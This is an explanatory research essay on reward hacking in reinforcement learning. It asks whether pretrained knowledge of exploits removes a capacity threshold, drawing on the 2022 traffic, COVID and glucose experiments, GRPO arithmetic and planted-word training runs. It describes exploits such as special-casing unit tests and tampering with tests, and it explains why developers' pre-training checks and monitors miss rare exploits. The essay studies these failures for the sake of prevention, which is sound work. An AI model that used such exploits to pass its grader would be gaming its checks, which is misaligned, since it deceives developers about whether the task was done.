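# Pretrained knowledge of exploits and whether reward hacking still has a capacity threshold

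## What a capacity threshold is, and what prior knowledge could change

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, receives a numerical score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Reward hacking is a failure of this training in which the system gets a high score without doing the task that its designers wanted the score to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting bonus items and never follows the course. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term for the same problem in large language models, whose developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to teach them complex work such as programming.

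The proxy reward is the score used in training, and the true reward measures what the designers wanted. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) explains that the two differ because a training score has to be measurable, which makes it simpler than the intention behind it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each, while the proxy counts only the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both rewards. A robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

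Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions), π and π′, such that J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′), where J is a policy's expected total reward. The definition requires only that such a pair exists. It does not cover whether or when training will reach π′, the bad policy.

A capacity threshold is a model size, or a level of ability, below which a system does not learn a given exploit (a particular way of reward hacking) and above which it does. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found such thresholds in some small agents trained from scratch. They called the sudden change a phase transition, in which the behaviour changes in kind and the true reward falls sharply, and they worried that these changes come with "little prior warning". Unlike those agents,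 a language model starts reinforcement learning after reading an enormous amount of human writing, some of it about cheating on tests. It may need only slight reinforcement to use an exploit that an agent trained from scratch would have to invent, and in that case size may no longer determine when reward hacking begins.

### From reading to reward

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, and picks up most of its knowledge of the world and of programming. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on selected examples of good responses, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing a document. Reinforcement learning usually comes last, so the model starts it with whatever it learned earlier. That may well include knowledge of reward hacking. Golechha, Black and Bloom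 of the UK AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, think that documents about reward hacking could easily enter pretraining data and may already have done so.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards based on people's judgement and rewards computed by a program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and then scores new ones. With verifiable rewards, a program does the scoring, such as a unit test that runs code the model wrote. A scoring model built on people's approval can give high marks to sycophancy (flattery and easy agreement), while a unit test covers only the cases its writer thought of.

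In a coding task with a weak test, the prompt might ask for a function that returns the median of any list of numbers, and show three lists with their medians. The grader runs the function on only those three lists, and gives 1 if every answer matches and 0 otherwise. The true reward would measure whether the function works on every list. A model could exploit this test in at least two ways. It could use special-casing, which means writing code that returns the expected answers for the three known lists without computing a median. It could also tamper with the test so that the test always reports success.

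Many current training runs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model samples a group of rollouts, which are complete attempts at the same prompt, and the grader scores each one. A rollout's advantage is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

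Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the median task. Two solve it honestly, one special-cases the three lists, and five fail. The average score is 0.375, so each of the three passing rollouts gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77. The special-cased program is reinforced as strongly as the honest ones because the grader gave it the same score. On a problem that the model cannot yet solve, if one rollout in eight passes by special-casing and the rest fail, that rollout gets an advantage of about +2.65. If all eight fail, or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the group gives the model little or nothing to learn from.

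*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with scores of 0 and 1 settles at a higher probability of scoring 1 than the starting model had. In the median task, honest and special-cased passes both score 1, and the theorem does not establish which of them accounts for the increase.

### Four conditions for an exploit to spread

Special-casing can go from rare to common during training only if four conditions hold. The model must be able to do it, which here means copying the three medians correctly and returning each for the right list. The idea must be available to the model from its pretraining data, the prompt, or a chance discovery earlier in training. The model must sometimes try it without being asked. Finally, the grader must score the attempt above the group's average.

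A model can know about an exploit without being able to carry it out, being inclined to use it, or gaining reward from it. A very small model may have been trained on a hundred complaints about programmers who special-case their tests and still fail to write a special case that works. A large model may explain the trick fluently when asked but never use it in real work. Another may use it at every opportunity and gain nothing, because the grader also checks a hidden test case.

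Researchers can also measure a model's ability to find exploits separately from its propensity to use them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* distinguishes how often a model finds exploits when told to look for them, which gives some indication of its ability and knowledge, from how often it uses them without being asked, which is its propensity. Golechha and colleagues likewise check whether a model knows of particular exploits before they test whether it is any more inclined to use them.

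A bit of arithmetic shows how the conditions combine. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, work on honest number puzzles, where they split the probability of solving a puzzle by a given route into the probability of starting down that route and the probability of completing it once started. The same split works for an exploit, with one more factor for the grader:

P(exploit earns reward) = P(model tries it) × P(it works, given a try) × P(grader accepts it, given that it works)

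If the model tries special-casing in 2% of rollouts, gets it right in half of those, and the weak test always accepts the result, then 1% of rollouts earn their reward this way before reinforcement learning begins. This is the exploit's starting rate, counting only successful attempts. Prior knowledge affects the starting rate by changing the rates that are multiplied to get it, rather than as a separate factor. A model that has read about special-casing may try it more often or make fewer mistakes when it does.

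A factor of zero anywhere stops the exploit, but the interesting cases with language models are tiny factors, because a model gives every possible text some probability. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, note that many texts are still so improbable that nobody will ever sample them. An event of probability s turns up at least once in n independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. In groups of 64 rollouts, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used, an exploit with a starting rate of one in a thousand appears in about 6% of groups, and one with a rate of one in a million appears in 0.006%. Methods like GRPO learn only from the attempts the model samples, as Zhou and Li stress, so an exploit that never turns up gets no reinforcement, however well it would have scored.

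Prime Intellect gives a list of conditions that overlaps with this one. The exploit's reward has to vary across the rollouts in a batch, the model needs a nonzero probability of producing the exploit, and the reward for the legitimate task must not dominate the update. The last condition adds to this list because honest solutions to the median task can earn the same above-average scores as special-casing, whereas only special-casing can earn them on a problem the model can't solve.

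### Two kinds of sudden change

Exploitation can rise suddenly for different reasons. In a capacity-driven transition, a model that was too weak to carry out the exploit or find it by search becomes able to do so as its size or ability increases. In an elicitation-driven transition, a change in reward, prompt or data draws out what the model could already do.

| | Size varies, knowledge stays the same | Knowledge varies, size stays the same |
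|---|---|---|
| Capacity-driven | Below some size the exploit does not spread, however long training lasts; above it, exploitation rises sharply | Little changes: a model that is too weak stays too weak after reading about the exploit |
| Elicitation-driven | No particular size marks the start; small and large models both exploit once something draws the behaviour out | Exploitation appears, or comes sooner, at a size where it was absent or rare |

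Mixed cases are possible, and perhaps more likely than either pure case. An agent with no prior knowledge must both discover an exploit and perform it. Text can supply the discovery, but the agent must still be able to perform the exploit, so knowledge might lower a threshold without removing it. For example, a small model that has read about special-casing could start using it at a size where an uninformed model would not, while tampering with the test remains too hard for both.

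Comparing pretrained models of different sizes cannot by itself separate the effect of capacity from that of prior knowledge, because a larger model usually also remembers more of what it read. A better design tests models of several sizes, each with and without extra knowledge of the exploit. One way to add that knowledge is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles that describe the exploit. Another easy check is to ask the model directly to use the exploit. If it succeeds when asked but does not use the exploit otherwise, lack of ability does not explain why.

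How much a model's capacity still matters depends partly on an unsettled question about reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues ask whether training on verifiable rewards extends what a model can do or mainly amplifies high-scoring outputs it could already produce. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that both can happen, at different stages of a run. The more that training works by amplification, the more it matters which exploits the model learned in pretraining.

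### Earlier, more frequent, harder to anticipate

The worry that prior knowledge makes reward hacking worse contains three claims, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

"Earlier" can mean at an earlier training step or at a smaller model size. In training steps, it is usually measured by onset, the step at which exploitation passes a stated rate. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) sets that rate at half of the sampled rollouts. Other studies use different rates, so their onsets are not comparable. The claim would be supported if a model that knows of the exploit reaches the same rate in fewer steps than an uninformed model of the same size, trained on the same tasks and reward, or if exploitation starts at a size where uninformed models never begin. Similar onsets in the two models would count against it.

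"More frequent" means that the model exploits more often at a given moment, before or after reinforcement learning. A higher starting rate in the informed model, or a larger share of exploiting rollouts after the same amount of training, would support this claim. It would count against the claim if a model could describe special-casing perfectly but used it no more often than before. The timing of the measurement matters because, if both models end up exploiting in nearly every rollout, a comparison at the end will show no difference, even if one got there much sooner.

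An exploit could well arrive earlier and be easier to foresee, so whether exploitation becomes harder to anticipate calls for separate evidence. The test is how well someone could have predicted the onset from measurements made before the run or on smaller models. Either of two results would support the claim if it were more common in informed models than in uninformed ones: exploits that nobody saw in advance taking over, or widely scattered onsets among models with the same starting rate. A starting rate that reliably predicted the onset would count against the claim.

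The opposite expectation is that prior knowledge makes reward hacking more gradual and easier to predict. A model that already knows of special-casing will probably do it occasionally from the start, so the exploit has a low but measurable rate, and developers can watch that rate rise gradually during reinforcement learning. If a behaviour starts at a rate of 1%, a developer who samples 300 rollouts has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Well-known exploits also have names and familiar forms, so a developer can write detectors for them before training, which is hardly possible for a trick that no one has thought of yet. On this view, an agent without prior knowledge is harder to predict, because its reward hacking can increase sharply when it crosses a capacity threshold.

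EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* tries to put this expectation to use by estimating an exploit's probability while it is still very low. The researchers start the model off with a few words of reasoning that lead towards the exploit, count how often the model goes on to use it, and correct for how unlikely the model was to write those words by itself. They then track the estimate over training. A simpler tool, which EleutherAI calls a canary, is an easily exploitable problem placed in an evaluation set to show when the behaviour is emerging.

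The mathematics of the update gives some support to both sides. Yao and colleagues derive the expected push on a single token. With only two behaviours to choose from, their formula reduces to the learning rate times p(1 − p) times the difference in advantage, where p is the exploit's current probability. The push is therefore never quite zero, and the exploit's probability can climb from the first step. But for the same difference in advantage, the push is about 250 times as strong at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.001. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces this factor to about 16 in very large groups where every other rollout fails.) A smooth process can thus look flat for a long time and then rise sharply. The rise may look gradual on a logarithmic scale but sudden to someone who notices exploits only once they fill a tenth of the rollouts.

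Much then depends on how low the starting rate is and whether anyone is measuring the right exploit. EleutherAI concedes that a precise estimate for one class of exploit may miss another that is more probable. Pretraining on a wide range of text exposes a model to many exploits. Training also samples far more rollouts than a check beforehand is likely to. A run of 500 steps with 1,024 rollouts each produces 512,000 attempts. An exploit with a constant rate of one in 100,000 would appear about five times in that run, but a developer who samples 1,000 rollouts beforehand has only about a 1% chance of seeing it.

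## Agents trained from scratch: the 2022 study that found thresholds

The idea that reward hacking has a capacity threshold comes largely from the experiments that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt published in January 2022. Researchers had been collecting examples of reward hacking for years, but Skalse and colleagues believe this was the first peer-reviewed work devoted to it. To see what happens under a flawed reward as agents become more capable, Pan and colleagues trained agents of many sizes on the same proxy reward and also recorded the true reward.

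Each agent was a neural network that learned a single task in a simulator, with no pretraining to supply ideas for exploits.

### Four simulators and nine proxy rewards

In the traffic simulator, the agent sets the acceleration of a few automated cars that share the road with simulated human drivers. In the COVID simulator, it tightens, relaxes or maintains a city's social distancing rules. It sees test results but not the true number of infections. In the glucose simulator, the agent gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.

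Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards for these environments and paired each with a true reward. Some proxies included the right considerations but weighted them badly, for example by penalising lane changes too little. Others replaced the intended quantity with a related one, such as average speed in place of commute time. One traffic proxy measured speed only near the point where cars merge. The researchers mainly varied the number of parameters in the agent's network, by two to four orders of magnitude depending on the environment.

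In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. Pan and colleagues counted four of those five as phase transitions. Three were in traffic, under proxies that penalised lane changes too little, rewarded average speed, or covered only the merge. The fourth was under a COVID proxy that left out the political cost of restrictions. In the fifth case, the glucose agents' true reward fell without a sudden change. The other four proxies, one in traffic, one in COVID and two in Riverraid, were also flawed, but larger networks did no worse under them.

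### What the larger agents did

The clearest case is a highway merge, where cars on an on-ramp try to join a busy road. The designers want a short average commute, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slows the highway traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the automated cars on the ramp so that they never merged. Cars on the highway far outnumber those on the ramp, so the average speed rose, but the blocked cars never finished their commutes.

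An invented example shows how the two rewards can favour different behaviour. Take ten cars on a one-kilometre road, nine on the highway and one on the ramp. If the tenth car merges, all ten travel at 20 metres per second and finish in 50 seconds. If it stops on the ramp, the other nine speed up to 25 metres per second and finish in 40 seconds, which raises the average speed of all ten to 22.5. But after five minutes the tenth car has still not arrived, and the average time on the road is already 66 seconds and rising. Whether blocking raises the average speed depends on how many cars are stuck on the ramp. With three of the ten stuck, the others would have to travel at more than 28.6 metres per second to bring the average above 20.

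The COVID case looks much less like cheating. Larger agents tightened restrictions earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. They did well on the proxy, which counted only public health and the economy. Their true reward fell because it also included the political cost of imposing rules before the public could see an outbreak. One could reasonably call this good pandemic policy, and whether it counts as reward hacking depends entirely on how much weight the true reward gives to political cost.

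The glucose case depends on a similar choice. The proxy was a medical measure of the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment to a patient who could not easily afford it. Larger agents reduced the risk further by giving more insulin, which made the treatment more expensive overall. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reused the simulator but put health in the true reward and savings on insulin in the proxy. An agent that counts as a reward hacker in one version could therefore do well on the true reward in the other.

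In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger agents steered better, survived longer and picked up points for passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose together. But some agents survived by exploiting a simulator bug that held the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on. Pan and colleagues still counted this as a case with no misalignment. Their tally of five in nine therefore describes how the true reward changed with agent size, not how many proxies had an exploit that some agent found.

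Pan and colleagues also varied capability without changing the size of the network. With the other Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth flying, longer training first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true reward. In the traffic environment, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward roughly constant and reduced the true reward. More widespread testing in the COVID simulator, which gives the agent a less noisy view of the epidemic, had a similar but slight effect. Evidently, factors other than network size can also lead an agent to exploit a flaw in its reward.

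### A threshold or a steep slope

True reward can fall suddenly even when ability improves gradually. Suppose that the best merging policy earns an average speed of 20 at every network size, while the best blocking policy that training can produce improves smoothly with size, from 18 to 22.5. Training favours merging until the network is large enough for blocking to exceed 20, then favours blocking, and the commute time jumps. The proxy reward starts to rise from that point without a jump, so a developer who watched it alone would see nothing alarming. This is much of why Pan and colleagues worried about monitoring.

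This mechanism predicts a real threshold, but a graph of reward against parameter count can appear to show one for other reasons. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the sizes are spaced and how many times each size was trained. If ten sizes are spaced evenly on a log scale over three orders of magnitude, each network has about 2.15 times as many parameters as the one before. A drop between two neighbouring sizes could then be an abrupt switch at one size or a steep decline spread over roughly a doubling.

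Chance in training can also make a gradual change look like a threshold. Suppose that 25%, 50% and 75% of runs would discover the exploit at three neighbouring sizes, from smallest to largest. A researcher who trains one agent at each size has a 75% chance of seeing a clean pattern, with no exploiting agent smaller than an honest one. Training five agents at the middle size would reveal the variation between runs about 94% of the time, because all five would agree only one time in sixteen.

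*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) gives closer evidence of a threshold, though for a different kind of failure. Language models train on a reward that they assess themselves, and above a critical number of problems, all their answers converge on the same one. Near that number, some runs collapse in this way and others don't, even though they differ only in sampling noise. The probability of collapse rises from 0 to 1 as the number of problems grows by a factor of a few. Because this sharp transition is in the probability of collapse, a single run near the boundary is weak evidence of where the boundary is.

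Laidlaw and colleagues reran the traffic, COVID and glucose environments five times each, changing only the random seed. Without safeguards, their traffic agents again blocked the on-ramp. The median true reward was about −57,400, against −2,280 for a policy that imitates human drivers, and the spread was small enough that all five runs must have ended far below the human-like policy. So the exploit was not a fluke of one training run. But the reruns do not test the threshold, because Laidlaw and colleagues used one network size per environment and tuned their settings partly to make sure that reward hacking would occur.

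They did vary something else that produced a sharp switch. In one set of runs, they penalised the agent for straying from the situations and actions typical of the human-like policy. The results for three strengths of this penalty were:

| Penalty coefficient | Median true reward, five runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −54,350 | 2,810 |
| 0.00002 | −1,350 | 30,280 |
| 0.00004 | −1,150 | 60 |

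Every run failed badly with the weakest penalty, and none did with the strongest, which was four times as large. At the middle setting, at least three of the five runs were fine, but a standard deviation of 30,280 is possible only if at least one was disastrous, so the outcome there depended partly on chance. If network size acts the same way, a measured threshold is a range of sizes over which the probability of failure changes quickly.

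The position of that band may also depend on how long training lasts. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a corrected proxy for the glucose environment that worked when new agents trained on it, but performance deteriorated when they trained for substantially more steps than its designers had used to correct it. A small network that looks safe at the end of one training run may therefore start reward hacking if it trains for longer.

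Pan and colleagues' results are strong evidence that large and small agents can behave differently under the same proxy, and that the change can happen within a narrow range of sizes, but they are weaker evidence for a precise size below which the exploit is impossible.

### Representing an exploit and finding it

There are two possible reasons why a larger network might exploit a reward that a smaller one does not. The smaller network may be unable to represent the exploit, because no setting of its parameters produces that behaviour, or such a setting may exist but training never finds it. Pan and colleagues changed the size of the network and trained it again, which alters both what the network can represent and what training finds, so their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

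Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability already allows for limits on what an agent can represent, because it applies to a pair of rewards relative to a given set of policies. A pair that is hackable on one set may be safe on a smaller one. In their cleaning robot example, the owner values three rooms equally but rewards the robot only for a clean attic. If the robot can only do nothing, clean the bedroom and kitchen, or clean the whole house, no switch between these options raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If it can also clean the attic alone, the pair becomes hackable, because switching to that from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

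Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, turns this into a comparison between agents. Define the gap of a policy π as its expected proxy reward minus its expected true reward, g(π) = J_proxy(π) − J_true(π), with both rewards on a common scale. If every policy in set A also belongs to set B, then the largest gap in B is at least as large as the largest gap in A:

sup g(π) over A ≤ sup g(π) over B

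The proof takes one line, since the search for the largest gap in B already covers everything in A. A wider network can generally copy a narrower one of the same design by setting its extra connections to zero, so the result applies to many comparisons of network size. But the result concerns the worst policy available, and Wahi stresses that a search through the larger set may miss an exploit that a more structured search through the smaller set finds quickly.

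Older work on Atari games shows that a small network can represent a good policy but have trouble learning it from the score. In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) trained large networks on ten games, including Riverraid, and then trained much smaller networks to copy the large ones' outputs. Copies with a fifteenth of the parameters played about as well as the originals. Even copies with 62,000 parameters, 4% of the original number, averaged 84% of the original scores. Small networks that learn the games directly from the score do considerably worse.

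Rusu and colleagues suspect that a larger network learns faster from rare successes. High scores often occur in only a small fraction of an agent's experience, and a network with little capacity can be very inefficient at learning from them. An exploit that an agent finds once in many attempts is this kind of rare success. However, the Atari networks used a method that estimates the value of every action and has to represent a series of different policies before reaching the final one, so the factor of fifteen may not apply to the traffic or insulin tasks.

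A researcher could run the same test on the highway merge by training a small network to copy a large agent that blocks the on-ramp. If the copy also blocked the ramp, that would show that the small network was large enough to represent the exploit.

I expect it would succeed, but I am guessing from how simple the behaviour is. A network that always brakes needs almost no parameters. The real policy may have to tell a car on the ramp from one on the highway, but that still looks easier than timing a merge.

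The COVID exploit probably requires a more capable network, because the agent has to tighten restrictions shortly before infections rise and relax them soon enough to limit economic damage.

Size may also affect which behaviours an agent tries. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) argues that a network's architecture and random starting weights shape how the agent explores before it has learned anything. Better search can also change behaviour abruptly. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot, the Half-Cheetah, that could always have cartwheeled but did so only after optimisation improved. The cartwheel beat earlier performance by so much that it broke the simulator.

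### Which obstacle pretraining could remove

Pretraining mainly affects whether an agent finds an exploit. If the small agents in the 2022 experiments failed mostly because they never came across the exploit during training, prior knowledge of it could have lowered the threshold. That knowledge would not have helped if the agents were unable to represent the exploit.

Copying a larger network resembles pretraining in that it gives the small network a solution it would have had difficulty finding. But copying provides far more help than pretraining on text, because it shows what the larger network would do in each situation, whereas a text usually only describes the solution. The instruction to stop on the on-ramp is nearly complete, but an agent told to tighten restrictions just before infections rise must still work out when that is. Prior knowledge should therefore lower the threshold most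 for exploits that are hard to think of and easy to perform, and least for those that take skill even once explained.

Hack rates still differ with model size among models pretrained on large amounts of text. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a hack rate of 8% at 1.5 billion parameters and 65% at 14 billion.

Prior knowledge of honest behaviour may offer little protection against reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues first trained their traffic agents to imitate a standard model of human driving, in which cars hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp. The agents still learned to block the ramp when reinforcement learning rewarded them for average speed.

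## Planted rewards: how an exploit's starting rate sets the time it takes to spread

To isolate the effect of an exploit's starting rate, an experiment needs an exploit that every model can carry out, so that differences in ability don't affect the result. Jessica Li ran such experiments for the company Prime Intellect, which published them in May 2026. She added a secret reward for using a particular word, such as "Tuesday", which even a small language model can write but few prompts call for. She then measured how many steps of reinforcement learning the word took to spread.

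### A word as an exploit

Li trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model from Meta, for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. Each response received this score:

training score = (1 − w) × visible reward + w × hidden reward

The visible reward measured how well the response followed the prompt's instructions. The hidden reward, which no prompt mentioned, was 1 if the response contained the chosen word and 0 otherwise. The weight w was fixed. The training score is the proxy reward, and the visible reward serves as the true reward.

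To compare starting rates, Li asked for a story about an ancient forest and trained the model separately on each of six words. Her percentages all match whole numbers of responses out of 640, or five batches, so the table includes those counts.

| Word | Starting rate | Matching count in 640 | Steps until half the responses contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 535 | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 50 | 11 |
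| Midnight | 1.56% | 10 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 3 | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 2 | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 1 | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

"Tuesday" started at one-fiftieth the rate of "forgotten" but took only about nine times as long to reach half the responses.

Li describes the relationship as roughly logarithmic above 1%, where each doubling of the starting rate shortens the spread by three to five steps, and flatter below 1%. Her figures look steeper below 1%, if anything. The fivefold drop in starting rate from "forgotten" to "midnight" adds 7 steps, and the roughly threefold drop from "midnight" to "ocean" adds 26 more. The relationship looks flat only between "ocean" and "copper", which differ by a single response in 640.

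Counts this small give only rough estimates of the true rates. One appearance in 640 is compatible with a rate from about 0.004% to 0.87% (a 95% confidence interval), and three appearances with about 0.1% to 1.4%, so even the order of the three rarest words is uncertain. Li also gives only one training time per word, with no repeat runs to measure how much the times vary by chance. The safest reading is that three words with starting rates below about 1% took more than twice as long as two more common ones.

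Besides rarity, the words differ in how well they fit into a forest story. "Copper" can describe a key or the colour of leaves, and rewarding it changed little else. Training on "Tuesday", which does not fit, produced a different type of story. Nine other words that Li tracked shifted by more than five percentage points; "iron" rose by 20. Some of the delay for "Tuesday" may come from having to change the rest of the story.

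### A simple model of the delay

A simplified model illustrates one reason a rare word takes longer to spread than a common one, even when both earn the same reward. The model leaves out most of what happened in Li's runs.

A simplified version of the problem treats each response as one yes/no choice. The model includes the word with probability p and earns 1, or leaves it out and earns 0. Training adjusts the log-odds L = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50% and about −6.5 when p is 0.16%. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that when k of the G rollouts in a group succeed, the GRPO update to L is exactly √(k(G − k))/G. This is also the standard deviation of the group's scores, and it approaches √(p(1 − p)) in very large groups.

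If c is a constant that stands for the learning rate, the log-odds then grow at the rate

dL/dt = c√(p(1 − p))

A small change in L changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

dp/dt = c[p(1 − p)]^(3/2)

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a general law for two-way choices under group normalisation, and it reduces to this equation when one option always scores 1 and the other 0. Integrating from a starting rate s up to one half gives the time to 50%:

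T = (2/c) × (1 − 2s)/√(s(1 − s))

For a rare exploit this is close to 2/(c√s), so an exploit that is four times as rare takes about twice as long.

Some trainers subtract the group's average score but do not divide by the standard deviation. The push on the log-odds is then c × p(1 − p), and the same steps lead to

T = (1/c) × [(1 − s)/s − s/(1 − s) + 2 ln((1 − s)/s)]

For small s this grows roughly as 1/s, so an exploit that is a quarter as common takes nearly four times as long. The next table compares both formulas with Li's results, with c chosen for each formula to match the 11 steps for "forgotten", whose starting rate is fairly well measured.

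| Word | Observed steps | Divided by the standard deviation | Not divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 18 | 27 | 47 |
| Ocean | 44 | 51 | 147 |
| Copper | 45 | 62 | 218 |
| Tuesday | just over 100, if it kept climbing | 88 | 431 |

The square-root formula is crude but does fairly well. It predicts that "Tuesday" takes eight times as long to spread as "forgotten", close to the ninefold difference that Li observed, while the version without division predicts a 39-fold difference. But the starting rates are uncertain, which greatly weakens the comparison. Across the plausible range for "Tuesday" alone, the square-root formula gives anything from 37 to about 550 steps.

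A more awkward problem with the good fit is that the square root appears only when groups are large enough to contain the exploit most of the time. In a group of eight, an exploit with a rate of 0.16% is missing about 98.8% of the time, and a group without it produces no update. When one rollout contains it, the update is √7/8, or about 0.33, however rare the exploit was. The average update therefore depends on how often such a group turns up, so it is proportional to p, much as it is without normalisation. With groups of eight, the normalised model predicts 41, 123, 181 and 353 steps for the four rarer words.

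Li does not state the group size or whether her runs divided by the standard deviation. Prime Intellect's *Training* gives a sample configuration with the same number of steps and batch size as hers, and eight rollouts per prompt. Prime Intellect's *bring your own algorithms* describes a default that does not divide by the standard deviation. If Li used those settings, her rare words spread about four times as fast, relative to "forgotten", as the simple model predicts. Perhaps their starting rates were higher than the listed ones. The optimiser may also have helped, since common ones such as Adam enlarge consistently small updates. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

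An algorithm can be designed to give rare successes more weight. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the gradients of several training methods as the gradient of the success probability p multiplied by a weight that depends on p. The weight is 1 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 1/p for maximum likelihood, with GRPO in between. With a weight of 1/p, the time to 50% grows only with the logarithm of 1/s, and the step from "forgotten" to "Tuesday" would only slightly more than double that time. In practice, when success is very rare, a group of N rollouts can raise the weight only to about N.

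Bay and Yearick's simulation shows that dividing by the standard deviation in the update helps training build on rare successes. They simulated training on 6,000 one-choice problems for 150 steps in groups of eight, starting from success rates measured on real mathematics problems. The quarter that started out hardest reached an average success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it. A setting that helps a model learn from rare correct answers will also help it learn from rare exploits, because the update depends only on the score.

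### What a developer would see

Under the square-root formula, with the constant from "forgotten", "Tuesday" takes 88 steps to reach 50% and stays below 5% for the first 74.

Li saw a similar pattern in runs where the hidden word was "silver". The share of responses containing the word stayed near zero, then climbed to about 50% over roughly 20 steps and remained high. In every run where the exploit took over, the variance of the hidden reward within each group peaked within two steps of take-off, when 34% to 58% of responses contained "silver".

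That peak would have appeared whatever caused the take-off, because the variance of a yes/no reward is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%, and Li defined take-off as the point where the word's rate crossed 50% and stayed there. At a rate of 5%, the variance is only 19% of its maximum. So the peak confirms that an exploit is spreading fast but gives no more warning than the exploit's own rate. A developer who did not know of the exploit would also have no separate hidden reward to measure.

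### Competition from the intended task

For "silver", Li used short writing tasks with checkable rules, such as writing exactly five sentences, using no commas and starting each sentence with a different letter. She varied how many rules counted toward the visible reward and how they were combined, but kept the prompts and the hidden reward the same.

"Silver" reached 50% after 38 steps when a response had to pass every check to earn any visible reward, which the model almost never managed. It took 47 steps when only the easiest check counted and 51 when passing any one check was enough; in both cases the visible reward was at its maximum from the start. When the visible reward was the average over all the checks, it could climb from 0.67 to 0.95, and the word took 58 steps. In the slowest run, the visible reward was an average of seven checks and rose from 0.72 to 0.9, and "silver" took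 77 steps.

Li explains this as competition between the two rewards for influence over each update. While the model can still improve at the intended task, that task accounts for most of the difference between good and bad rollouts. Once the visible reward is stuck at its minimum or maximum, only the hidden word separates them.

Normalisation makes this competition easy to calculate. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a rollout's advantage in a group of n as

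A = √(n − 1) × d/√(d² + nV)

where d is the difference between its score and the average of the others, and V is the variance of the others' scores. Suppose one rollout in eight contains "silver". If the other seven have identical scores, V is zero and the advantage is 2.65, even if the word adds only a thousandth of a point. If the others' scores have a standard deviation as large as d, the advantage falls to 0.88. A trainer that does not divide by the standard deviation would not magnify tiny differences like this.

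Li gives one run for each, but 38 and 77 steps, with the same word on the same prompts, are far enough apart to suggest a real effect, which would mean that the starting rate alone does not determine the onset. Smaller gaps are weaker evidence. The visible reward was flat in three of the runs, so by this reasoning they should have taken off at about the same time, but they ranged from 38 to 51 steps.

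A rule that forbids an exploit can speed up its spread. Li added a check against the letter "v", which "silver" contains, and "silver" spread more readily. Many ordinary words also contain a "v", so the new rule made the visible reward harder to raise, and it competed less with the hidden reward.

Instructions in the prompt also changed when "silver" took off. With no extra message, this happened at step 64. It happened at step 41 when a message told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours, and at step 51 when a message permitted it to optimise for any scoring pattern. In a larger, three-billion-parameter version of Llama, "silver" took off at step 66 with no message and step 53 with the ban on metals, but did not take off within 100 steps in the run with permission. Li suspects that mentioning metals makes "silver" more likely even when the message forbids them. Measuring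 the word's starting rate under each message would test this directly. The larger model was no quicker than the smaller one under any message, which is unsurprising for an exploit that takes no skill.

Developers who test a hard task before training on it can easily miss an exploit. Prime Intellect's training guide suggests that a task is too hard if the model earns nothing in ten or more attempts. Ten attempts would miss an exploit with a starting rate of 0.16% about 98% of the time. If the developer trains on the task anyway, the exploit will be the only behavior that earns reward.

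### From a capacity threshold to a sampling threshold

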